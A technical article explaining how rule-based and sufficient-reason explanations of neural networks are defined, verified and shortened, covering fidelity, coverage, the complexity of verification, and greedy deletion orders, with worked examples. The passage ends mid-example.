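# Size and fidelity in rule-based explanations of neural networks, and why greedy methods cannot guarantee the smallest explanation

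## What a rule-based explanation claims and how its size is measured

A rule-based explanation of a neural network is a statement of the form "if these conditions on the input hold, the network outputs this class". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives a typical rule for a model that judges loans: if the applicant's FICO credit score is at most 649, the model predicts a bad loan. That model was a collection of decision trees, but rules about networks have the same form. A network computes its output through a long chain of sums and thresholds, and nobody can see from that chain why one applicant fails. Researchers use rules because a person can check them against a case.

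People who use such rules want them to be short and to hold without exception, but these goals conflict. Many methods that search for short rules are greedy, meaning that they take whichever step looks best at the moment and never undo it. A greedy method can return a rule that holds without exception and still miss a much shorter one that also does.

In the definitions below, a network is a function f that takes an input x, a list of n features such as pixels, words or the columns of a table, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) uses a network small enough to follow on paper, with three input features that are each 0 or 1. On the input (1,1,1), the next layer computes the weighted sums 6, 9 and 11. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves these sums unchanged, and the output layer computes 15 for the first class and −4 for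 the second. The network outputs the class with the larger number, which is the first.

At that input, the network has the same explanations as the Boolean function x₃ OR (x₁ AND x₂), which gives class 1 if x₃ = 1 or if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and class 0 otherwise. This function can be checked by hand, and it is used in place of the network from here on.

### One decision or the whole network

Take a single decision, the class f(x) of one input x. Choose a set S of features, hold them at their values in x, and let all the other features take any values whatever. If the class never changes, S is a sufficient reason for the decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write the condition as

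∀z: f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x)

Here z ranges over all inputs, and (x_S; z_rest) is the hybrid input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from z. Much of the literature calls S an abductive explanation. Some papers, including Cooper and Amgoud's *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024), keep that name for sets with no superfluous member and call the others "weak".

Every sufficient reason S can be written as a rule, which *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) gives in this form: IF each feature in S has its value from x, THEN the class is f(x). In the three-feature function, {3} is a sufficient reason for the decision at (1,1,1), and the matching rule is "if x₃ = 1, then class 1". This rule comes from one input but applies to every input with x₃ = 1.

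Fixing exact values suits features with few possible values. For a continuous feature such as income, a condition like "income = 41,237" applies to almost nobody, so many rules use ranges. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines rules broadly enough to cover both. A rule is a statement φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input x and ψ is a condition on the network's output N(x). The rule is correct if the implication holds for every x.

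Describing a whole network takes a set of rules. For the three-feature function four will do:

- if x₃ = 1, then class 1
- if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, then class 1
- if x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0, then class 0
- if x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0, then class 0

Each of the eight possible inputs meets the conditions of at least one rule, and no rule is wrong for any input. The rule set comes close to Wurm's ideal of one that is always correct, determines the output for every input, is small, and is quick to obtain.

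Rule sets for real networks usually don't assign exactly one class to every input. Some inputs meet the conditions of no rule, and others meet those of two rules with different classes. Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, handle both cases by convention. An input that no rule covers gets the class that the model most often gives to such inputs in the training data. Where rules conflict, the input gets the class of the rule that agrees with the model more often. Part of the measured agreement can therefore come from the default class rather than from the rules.

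### Fidelity and coverage

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the explanation and the network agree. For a rule set, it is usually measured over a whole collection of inputs, but for a single rule, only over the inputs that meet the rule's conditions. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) define single-rule fidelity this way in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, and Ribeiro and colleagues call the same quantity precision. Coverage is the share of inputs to which a rule, or at least one rule in a set, applies. Fidelity means little without coverage, because a rule that applies to only one input can have perfect fidelity but is rarely useful.

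Rules can have high fidelity to a network that is often wrong. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, extract rules from a network that classifies scientific papers. On their Citeseer dataset, the network classifies 61.7% of the papers correctly, and the rules agree with the network on 83.5%.

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) gives an example in which the positive verdict on a restaurant review is explained by the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". The explanation has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The precision was measured on randomly altered copies of that one review that keep the four words, while the coverage is the share of all reviews in the dataset that contain them. The figures therefore don't show that 97% of the reviews containing these words are positive.

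Coverage can be measured by counting the inputs a rule covers in a dataset, or by the volume it covers in a bounded space. Mullins (2023) points out in *The Shape of Explanations* that volume fails when a feature has no upper or lower limit and the distribution of inputs is unknown. Every rule that leaves that feature unbounded then has infinite coverage, so volume cannot distinguish broad rules from narrow ones.

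### The domain behind the word "exact"

A rule-based explanation has exact fidelity if it agrees with the network on every input in a stated domain. These domains vary widely between papers, so readers need to know the domain to interpret a claim of exact fidelity.

The strictest choice is the whole input space. In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), each feature has a lower and an upper limit, and the class must stay the same for every combination of values between them. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small ball around x, so the features outside S may change only if the whole input stays within a distance ε of x. An image classifier can pass this test with few fixed pixels because the other pixels may change only slightly. The result therefore does not guarantee the same class for an image outside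 the ball, even if it has the same fixed pixels.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) also discusses less demanding definitions, including one that tests only a single replacement. In that test, every feature outside S takes a fixed baseline value, such as the blank token that language models use for a masked word.

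A domain can also be a data sample, as in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024). Suppose the sample for the three-feature function contains only (1,1,1), (0,1,1) and (0,0,0). The rule "if x₂ = 1, then class 1" is exact on the sample, but it fails on the unseen input (0,1,0). Cooper and Amgoud find that working from a sample greatly reduces the worst-case computation needed to find an explanation, but sacrifices a property that keeps the explanations of different decisions coherent with one another.

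The size of the smallest sufficient reason depends on the domain. Features that suffice on a large domain also suffice on any smaller domain inside it, so enlarging the domain can make the smallest sufficient reason longer but never shorter. For the three-feature function at (1,1,1), the smallest sufficient reason fixes one feature when the domain is the whole input space. It fixes none when the domain contains only the inputs that differ from (1,1,1) in at most one place, because all of those inputs have class 1.

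The largest domain is not always the right one. Holding some features fixed and varying the rest produces inputs that never occur in practice, and Bassan and colleagues warn that a network's behaviour on these inputs can mislead us about which features suffice. Cooper and Amgoud exclude impossible inputs from the start. In one of their examples, the classifier outputs 1 if either of two features is 1. At the input (0,0), a sufficient reason needs both features. But if the combination "first feature 1, second feature 0" cannot occur, the second feature is enough, since its being 0 forces the first to be 0 as well. Two exact explanations of the same decision can therefore differ in length if they assume different domains.

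### What people count as size

The size of a single rule is usually measured by its number of conditions. For a sufficient reason, this is the number of features in S, which Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) use to judge the quality of an explanation in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. A rule set can also be measured by its number of rules and its total number of conditions. The four rules above have at most two conditions each and seven in total. Lakkaraju and Caruana separately track the number of rules, the largest number of conditions in any condition part, and the total number of conditions. This is sensible because one count can shrink while another grows.

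The counts also depend on which conditions are allowed. Wurm includes rules that apply when at least r out of t statements are true, such as "at least two of these five symptoms". If conditions can only be joined with "and", expressing this takes ten rules of two conditions each.

Two rule sets can be close in size by one measure and far apart by another. Cavalcante and Rocha report that on Cora, a dataset of 2,708 papers linked by citations, their rule set reaches 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules. These rules average 8.05 conditions each, or about 620 in total, and the ten with the widest coverage apply to 79.8% of the papers. For an older method, LogicXGNN, they report 78.6% fidelity with 318 rules averaging 9.41 conditions each, or nearly 3,000 in total. The two methods have similar numbers of conditions per rule, but LogicXGNN's total is almost five times as large and its fidelity is lower.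 The trade-off between size and fidelity therefore doesn't always hold when comparing methods, since a better method can improve on both.

The same experiment produced sufficient reasons for single papers, and these are far longer than the rules. Each entry in a sufficient reason is a word in the paper being explained or in a paper at most two citation links away. On Cora, the median sufficient reason has 32 entries, the mean is 67.4, and the largest has 2,426. The sufficient reasons come with a proof of sufficiency, which the 77 rules do not have. The two lengths are not quite comparable, because a condition in one of the 77 rules tests whether a word occurs in a paper's sufficient reason. That reason must therefore be computed before the rule can be applied to a new paper.

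### Dropping a condition widens a rule

Removing a condition from a rule makes it shorter but can make it false. The table shows this for several class 1 rules in the three-feature function, which has eight possible inputs.

| Rule for class 1 | Conditions | Inputs it applies to | Of these, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
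| no condition | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| x₃ = 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Dropping a condition from a rule doubles the number of inputs it covers, because a feature that had one permitted value now has two. The rule stays exact only if all the added inputs also have class 1. Dropping x₃ = 1 from the longest rule adds (1,1,0), which has class 1. Dropping x₂ = 1 next adds (1,0,1), which has class 1, and (1,0,0), which does not, so the rule is no longer exact. Adding conditions to an exact rule keeps it exact, because this only removes inputs on which the rule was right.

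Cooper and Amgoud prove in general that if one rule's conditions are a subset of another's, the shorter rule covers every input the longer one covers. On the full input space, it covers strictly more. When impossible inputs are excluded, the two rules may cover the same inputs, as with "pregnant" and "pregnant and a woman".

The guarantee holds only between such nested rules. "A woman" and "pregnant" have one condition each but very different coverage, and a short rule about a rare value can cover less than a long rule about common ones. Ribeiro and colleagues, who want wide coverage but search for short rules because that is easier, write only that short rules are likely to cover more. Adding a condition can also make a rule less accurate if the rule is allowed exceptions, as with δ-sufficient reasons, which need to preserve the class only with probability δ. For example, "if x₁ = 1, then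 class 1" is right on three of its four inputs, but adding the condition x₃ = 0 leaves a rule that is right on one of two.

Yuan and colleagues observe that rules with high fidelity typically need more conditions, and that longer rules cover fewer inputs, so a rule set needs more of them to cover the same data.

### Subset-minimal and minimum

The set of all n features is always a sufficient reason, because nothing is left to vary. A sufficient reason is therefore of little use unless it is also small, which can be defined in two ways. An explanation is subset-minimal if removing any of its features would make it insufficient. It is minimum, or cardinality-minimal, if no valid explanation has fewer features. Every minimum explanation is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal explanation may not be minimum, as the network of Bassan and Katz shows.

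At the input (1,1,1), the set {1,2} is sufficient because fixing features 1 and 2 at 1 keeps the class at 1 whatever the value of x₃. If feature 1 is also free to change, the input (0,1,0) gives class 0, and if feature 2 is freed instead, (1,0,0) gives class 0. Neither feature can be freed, so {1,2} is subset-minimal. (Features 1 and 3 form what the literature calls a contrastive set, because changing only these two features can change the class.) But {3} is also sufficient and is half the size. It is minimum because the only smaller set is the empty one, and the class can change when no features are fixed.

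The two explanations share no features, so removing features from {1,2} cannot produce {3}. The difference in size can also be much larger. For the function x₁₀₁ OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND x₁₀₀), the input of all ones has a subset-minimal explanation with 100 features and a minimum explanation with only one. An input can also have more than one minimum explanation. If the class is 1 whenever x₁ or x₂ is 1, then {1} and {2} are both minimum explanations at (1,1).

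### Greedy methods, P and NP

A greedy method makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it. For example, someone who pays 30 cents with coins worth 25, 10 and 1 by always taking the largest coin that fits will use six coins, a 25 and five 1s, when three 10s would have been enough. Once they take the 25, no later choice can reduce the total to three coins. Similarly, a method that shortens the explanation at (1,1,1) by discarding feature 3 first can then only end at {1,2}.

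One could avoid the mistake by trying every set of features, but n features have 2ⁿ subsets, more than a billion for n = 30. Computer scientists classify problems by how many steps it takes to solve them or to check an answer. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, even if finding the certificate takes far longer. A filled-in sudoku grid is one such certificate. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Whether P and NP are the same is an open question, but most researchers expect that they differ. If they do, no NP-hard problem can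 be solved in polynomial time.

The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Deciding whether a rule about a network always holds is one of them, because the rule is refuted by a single input that meets its conditions but that the network assigns to a different class. Wurm proves that this problem is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in co-NP.

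## Checking whether a rule always holds

Every method that produces exact rules repeatedly checks whether the network ever breaks a candidate rule. Suppose the rule fixes the features in S at their values in x. A program called a verifier keeps those features fixed, lets the others vary over the domain, and searches for an exception, meaning an input that the network puts in a different class from x. This search is called a verification query. If no exception exists, S is a sufficient reason and the rule is exact on that domain.

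With more than two classes, the verifier can run one search for each rival class. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that extracts rules about handwritten digits. To check a rule for the digit 5, the tool tests whether the network's output for 0 can ever exceed its output for 5, then repeats the test for the other eight rival digits. The rule holds only if none of the nine queries finds such a case.

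### Why the query is hard

Checking a rule is hard because of the ReLUs, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find an exception to the rule, or show that this on/off pattern has none, in polynomial time. But k ReLUs have up to 2ᵏ patterns, so checking them all can take exponential time.

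The same observation shows that the query is in NP. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses the on/off pattern as the certificate that an exception exists. An earlier proof, published with *Reluplex* (2017), one of the first solvers for these queries, used the exception itself as the certificate but did not show that this input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits.

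To show that the query is also NP-hard, Sälzer and Lange turn a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 when at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 when all three are 0. The network computes this for each clause and adds up the results, so m clauses give a total of m only if all of them are satisfied. Since the inputs could also be fractions, the network needs a second part, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. (The corresponding part of the older proof let every value between 0 and 1 through.) A fast method for verification queries would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast.

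Sälzer and Lange prove that the query stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). Finding an exception is thus NP-complete, which fits Wurm's result that deciding whether a rule always holds is co-NP-complete. The query can be answered in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

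### How a verifier works

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* contains a network small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs are x₁, between 0 and 0.7, and x₂, between 0.2 and 0.5. Two ReLUs compute a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The outputs are a + b for the first class and a − b for the second. At the input (0.7, 0.2), the outputs are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts the first class.

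Take the rule "if x₁ = 0.7, then the first class". The verifier replaces the free feature x₂ with its whole interval and propagates intervals through the network, which gives a between 0.9 and 1.2 and b between 0.2 and 0.5. The first output is therefore at least 1.1 and the second at most 1.0. This proves, without testing individual inputs, that the rule holds for every x₂.

The rule "if x₂ = 0.2, then the first class" is harder to check. With x₁ free, the first output is at least 0.2 and the second is at most 0.9, so the bounds are not enough to tell whether the rule always holds. (The paper prints 0.5 instead of 0.9, but the conclusion is the same.) Interval bounds are loose because they don't account for both outputs depending on the same a and b.

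The verifier can now split the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂. When the difference is negative, b is zero and both outputs equal a. For example, the input (0.1, 0.2) gives both classes an output of 0.3. The first class does not have the larger output, so the rule fails.

Splitting can also prove that a rule holds. Suppose the network added 0.1 to its first output. The intervals would still overlap, because the first output's minimum would be 0.3 and the second's maximum would be 0.9. But splitting on b would show that the first output exceeds the second by exactly 0.1 when b is off and by at least 0.1 when b is on, so the rule would hold.

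Most leading verifiers automate this procedure, which is called branch-and-bound. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe it as a loop:

1. Search directly for an exception, by repeatedly adjusting an input so that a rival class gains on the rule's class. If the search succeeds, stop and return the exception.
2. Compute a lower bound on the lead of the rule's class over its closest rival. If the bound is positive, this part of the problem contains no exception.
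3. Otherwise, pick a ReLU whose sign is still open, split the problem into an "on" part and an "off" part, and repeat the steps for each.

The verifier has proved the rule once no part remains open. The number of parts can double with every split, so practical verifiers also stop at a time limit. A query can therefore end in a proof, a counterexample (an exception to the rule), or a timeout, which doesn't settle whether the rule holds.

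Timeouts can make explanations much larger. De Palma and colleagues report that earlier work could compute subset-minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. They tried to compute them for a network with about 230,000 ReLUs on three 784-pixel MNIST images of handwritten digits, allowing 60 seconds per query. The computation took about four hours per image and found no counterexamples. The explanations averaged 452 pixels, all kept because queries had timed out. They were still sufficient reasons, but it was unclear how many of the pixels were unnecessary. The method De Palma and colleagues propose reports undecided pixels separately.

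Even the best current verifiers cannot settle some queries within the time allowed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 queries about six image classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 queries (5%) timed out, and the share ranged from 1.3% for one network to 14.3% for another. These conditions were favourable, because the networks had been trained with methods meant to make such proofs possible and the queries let each pixel change by at most 8/255 of its range.

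### When a proof is wrong

Verifiers can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Even so, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample without supplying it. Agate, an early and unfinished tool, did so 955 times, while α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 queries, did so once. False proofs are hard to detect because nobody knows the right answer to many difficult queries. Some of the competition's tests therefore use networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, or networks built from logical formulas whose answers are known in advance.

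Rounding is another problem, because most proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while computers round after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of these operations and change their behaviour accordingly. They misled every verifier they tested, which shows that a proof about the mathematical function may not hold for the program that runs it. Because they designed the networks to deceive, the result is little evidence of how often proofs fail for ordinary networks.

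### Restricting the check to a small ball

Queries are easier to answer when the free features can move only a little, as in the ε-balls that Refaeli and colleagues use. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) calls the resulting explanations distance-restricted. Ordinary sufficient reasons are the special case with the largest possible distance. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), the restricted explanation is no longer valid globally, but existing tools for testing robustness to small changes can check it.

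The two-input network shows why this helps. The rule "if x₂ = 0.2, then the first class" fails when x₁ is unrestricted. But if x₁ stays within 0.3 of its value of 0.7, then x₁ − x₂ is always positive and both ReLUs stay on. The first output is at least 0.8 and the second at most 0.7, so interval bounds prove the rule without splitting.

Written out in full, however, the proved rule is "if x₂ = 0.2 and x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.7, then the first class". The ball puts a condition on every free feature, and the usual measure of size doesn't count these conditions, though they can greatly reduce coverage. If a rule leaves 20 features free, each ranging from 0 to 1, and each may move by 0.1 in either direction, the ball fills at most 0.2²⁰, or about one part in 10¹⁴, of the space that the unrestricted rule would cover. If all features are 0 or 1 and ε is below 1, the ball contains only x itself,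 so even a rule with no conditions passes the check.

Other restrictions have the same effect. Gopinath and colleagues check a rule inside the smallest box that contains the training images it applies to. If the proof fails, their tool repeats the check on smaller regions, down to a single training image, where the proof always succeeds.

Verifiers have been tested less on whole input spaces. Ladner and colleagues report that most existing benchmarks cover only small regions around data points or parts of the input space. One benchmark that covers the full space consists of control tasks with just two to six inputs.

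### Other types of rule, and whole sets

The rules so far fix features at exact values. Wurm asks whether more expressive rules are harder to check, and whether a set of rules is consistent and exhaustive. A set is consistent if some network could obey all its rules, and exhaustive if the rules leave at most one possible output for each input. The table gives Wurm's results for ReLU networks.

| Type of rule | What its condition can express | Checking one rule | Deciding consistency or exhaustiveness |
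|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | Intervals for single features, combined with "and", "or" and "not" | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard |
| Oblique | Linear inequalities, such as "debt exceeds half of income" | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard |
| MofN | At least, exactly or at most r of t conditions hold | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard |
| Monotonicity | If x gets a class and y is at least as large in given respects, y gets it too | co-NP-complete | Polynomial time |

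For the first three types, the certificate that a rule fails consists of the on/off pattern of the ReLUs and a list of the inequalities that the exception satisfies. Once these are fixed, the remaining problem is linear. A monotonicity rule compares two inputs, so Wurm joins two copies of the network and checks an oblique rule on the pair. More expressive conditions therefore don't put the check in a harder complexity class.

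A network with a constant output obeys every monotonicity rule, so a set of these rules is always consistent and never exhaustive. The polynomial-time result for these rules is therefore less useful than it looks, because checking either property requires no computation.

Once a verifier has proved every rule for the same network, the rules are also known to be consistent, because that network obeys them all. Gaps between the rules still need a separate check. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) describes an extractor that handles gaps by building conditions that together cover every declared input. The extractor succeeds only if bounds determine the answer in every case it has not proved impossible.

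Wurm also proves that if a finite set of propositional, oblique and MofN rules is both consistent and exhaustive, the network that satisfies it must be constant. For example, a network might output its input x for every x between 0 and 1. Finitely many rules divide this range into finitely many pieces, and on at least one piece the output takes infinitely many values. A rule's conclusion can restrict the output to a set of values, but it cannot specify which value belongs to which x. The theorem concerns numerical outputs, and finitely many rules can still determine the class of every input, as the four rules for the three-feature function do.

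### Sampling instead of proving

Sampling estimates how often a rule holds instead of proving that it always does. One draws random inputs that meet the rule's conditions, runs the network on them, and records how often it outputs the rule's class. This works for a network of any size, even if its weights are secret, and Anchors uses it to decide which rules to accept.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of the estimate. With N independent samples, the probability that the estimated fidelity is off by t or more is at most

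2 · exp(−2Nt²)

For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, the number of samples N must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400. N does not depend on the number of features, but halving the permitted error quadruples it.

A run without exceptions gives a tighter limit. If a share p of the inputs are exceptions, the chance of drawing N random samples and seeing none is (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 1,000, this chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the exception rate is at most about 0.3%. But 30 free binary features have about 1.07 billion combinations, so that rate still allows up to about 3 million exceptions. Ruling out a single exception with the same confidence would take about 3.2 billion random samples, three times as many as trying every combination once.

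These figures assume that the samples were not used to choose the rule. Suppose a method tests 1,000 candidate rules on 1,000 samples each, and every rule has a true exception rate of 0.3%. About 50 of the rules will show no exceptions by luck, and if the method keeps only rules with no observed exceptions, it will keep those.

Gopinath and colleagues found that rules that were right on every training example they applied to could still be wrong on test data. The rules test the values of neurons inside the network. One was meant to pick out images that the network correctly classifies as a 2. It applied to 917 training images, but was right on only 94.7% of the test images it selected. Another was meant to find images that CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, misclassifies. It was right on all 21 training images it applied to, but on only 36% of the test images.

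The verifier's results on the digit rules also varied. A rule for the digit 5 had no exceptions among 4,332 training images or in the test data, and the verifier proved it in 15 seconds inside the box around those training images. For the rule for the digit 2, the verifier excluded six of the nine rival digits and timed out on the other three, after 20 minutes in total.

As in the restaurant review example, fidelity measured on a sample holds only for inputs drawn the same way, while a proof covers every input in its domain, however rare.

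### What one may say after each check

Suppose a network predicts a bad loan for one applicant, and a method proposes the rule "if the credit score is 640, the network predicts a bad loan". The explanation the applicant can receive depends on whether a check shows that this rule always holds.

| Result | Justified statement |
|---|---|
| Proof over the whole domain | Anyone with a score of 640 gets this prediction, whatever their other details, within the stated limits. |
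| Proof inside an ε-ball | Anyone with a score of 640 gets this prediction if their other details stay within the stated distance of yours. |
| Counterexample | The rule has at least one exception, and here it is. It may still be right in most cases. |
| Timeout | We don't know whether the rule always holds. |
| 1,000 fresh samples, no exceptions | With 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of applicants with a score of 640, drawn in the same way, get a different prediction. |
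| 18,400 fresh samples, some exceptions | The rule is not exact. With 95% confidence, its fidelity for applicants drawn in this way is within one percentage point of our estimate. |

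## Shortening a rule by deleting conditions

A verifier judges one rule at a time. The usual way to get a short rule out of it is to start with a long rule that certainly holds and delete conditions one by one, as long as the verifier can prove that the rest still holds. To explain the class f(x), the deletion algorithm starts by fixing all n features at their values in x:

1. Choose an order for the features, and let S contain all of them.
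2. Take the next feature i and ask the verifier whether S without i is a sufficient reason.
3. If the verifier proves that it is, remove i from S, which frees the feature. Otherwise, keep i in S permanently.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had one turn, and return S.

The algorithm is greedy because it never revisits a decision. It comes from logic, where it removes formulas from a contradictory set until every remaining formula is needed for the contradiction. Ignatiev and colleagues applied it to networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) extended it to larger image classifiers by letting the free pixels change only by a small, bounded amount.

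The table follows the algorithm for the three-feature function x₃ OR (x₁ AND x₂) at the input (1,1,1), with the features in numerical order.

| Feature tried | Features still fixed | Verifier's answer | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | Proof, because x₃ = 1 | {2,3} |
| 2 | 3 | Proof, because x₃ = 1 | {3} |
| 3 | none | Counterexample (0,0,0) | {3} |

The algorithm finds a counterexample for each feature it keeps. Wu and colleagues return these to the user, with no extra computation, as examples of how the decision could change.

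### Why one pass is enough

A feature kept early cannot become removable later, after other features have gone, because fixing more features never breaks a sufficient reason, just as adding conditions to an exact rule keeps it exact. This property, called monotonicity, also means that no subset of an insufficient set is sufficient.

Let S be the set that the algorithm returns, and take any feature i in S. When the algorithm tried to delete i, the current set Sᵢ contained S, and the verifier found a counterexample for Sᵢ without i. Since S without i is a subset of Sᵢ without i, it is not sufficient either. Removing several features from S leaves a subset of S without one of them, which is also not sufficient, so S is subset-minimal.

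Wu and colleagues show that the returned set is sufficient if the verifier never "proves" a false rule, and subset-minimal if the verifier also settles every query. This argument does not apply to rules with exceptions, because adding a condition to such a rule can make it less accurate.

### How much the order matters

The function x₁₀₁ OR (x₁ AND … AND x₁₀₀) had one subset-minimal explanation with 100 features and another with a single feature. Deletion can return either, depending on the order in which it tries the features. With n features, the function becomes xₙ OR (x₁ AND … AND xₙ₋₁). At the input where all features are 1, if the algorithm tries xₙ first, it can free xₙ because the other features still guarantee class 1. It then cannot free any of the others, so it returns n−1 features, or nine when n = 10. If it tries any other feature first, it returns only xₙ.

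The ratio between the two results is n−1, which grows without limit, so no constant approximation factor holds for deletion in general. The two cases differ only in the order of deletion, with the same function, input, verifier and number of queries.

In this example, a random order does badly only one time in n, but bad orders are common for other functions. Suppose the class is 1 if x₁ = 1 or if at least ten of the features x₂ to x₁₀₁ are 1, and the input is again all ones. The algorithm frees x₁ if at least ten of the other features are still fixed when it reaches x₁, which happens for 91 of the 101 possible positions of x₁ in the order. A random order therefore gives ten features instead of one about 90% of the time.

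Some deletion order always leads to a minimum explanation. Suppose M is a minimum explanation and the algorithm tries to delete the features outside M first. Every deletion succeeds, because the remaining set still contains M. The algorithm then keeps all of M, because no feature in M is superfluous. But choosing this order requires knowing M already, and even ten features have 3.6 million possible orders.

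### Choosing an order

In practice, researchers score the features by importance and try freeing the least important first, since that is least likely to change the class. Bassan and Katz take the scores from LIME, a method that alters many features at random and fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs.

VeriX instead orders pixels by sensitivity, which it measures by changing one pixel at a time and recording how far the network's confidence in its predicted class falls. For traffic signs, it sets the pixel to zero. For handwritten digits, whose background pixels are already zero, it inverts the pixel's brightness. On MNIST digits, Wu and colleagues got explanations averaging 180.6 of 784 pixels with this order and 294.2 with a random one. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, the averages were 357.0 and 383.5. They also tried 100 random orders for each of ten digits, and the sensitivity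 order almost always gave a smaller explanation than the random orders did.

Replacing a pixel with a single value may miss the value that lowers the network's confidence most. VeriX's successor, VeriX+ (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*), instead lets each pixel vary over its whole permitted interval while the others stay fixed. Bound propagation then gives a lower bound on the output for the predicted class, and VeriX+ considers the pixels with the highest bounds first. The table compares the two systems on fully connected and convolutional networks. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small photographs of objects and animals.

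| Network | Pixels, VeriX | Pixels, VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX | Seconds, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 | 179.5 | 92.3 | 28.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 | 100.8 | 439.2 | 42.0 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 | 333.6 | 614.9 | 149.7 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569.0 | 355.8 | 1,897.6 | 251.0 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 465.8 | 438.0 | 238.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 553.5 | 1,617.0 | 371.1 |

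The difference in size comes entirely from the order, while the times also reflect the binary search described below. The new order shortened the traffic-sign explanations by about 37%, but the digit explanations by only about 4%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the digit explanations were already close to the minimum, but they did not compute the minimum.

De Palma and colleagues changed the score again, ranking each pixel by a lower bound on the difference between the predicted class's output and the highest output of any other class. They used this difference because a rule fails when another class's output reaches the predicted class's, even if the predicted class's own output has hardly fallen.

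Newer measurements on tabular data show that a sensitivity order can also make explanations longer. Refaeli and colleagues compared a sensitivity order with a fixed order on nine datasets, using networks that add up the outputs of small subnetworks. Each subnetwork takes one or two features as input. When every pair of features had its own subnetwork, the sensitivity order gave shorter explanations on five datasets and longer ones on four. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the average explanation shrank from 50.3% of the features to 39.9%. On Adult, which contains census data, it grew from 45.2% to 52.8%. In networks with fewer pairs, the sensitivity order gave shorter explanations on six of the nine datasets.

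Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that choosing a good deletion order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, and this is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their own method does not use an order. Deletion returns a sufficient and subset-minimal set whatever the order, so a poor guess about importance makes the explanation longer but not wrong.

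Scores for single features have a further weakness, because features that don't matter individually can matter together. A network with one ReLU shows how this misleads the algorithm. Let its output for class 0 always be 0, and its output for class 1 be

0.9·x₁₀ + ReLU(x₁ + … + x₉ − 8) − 0.5

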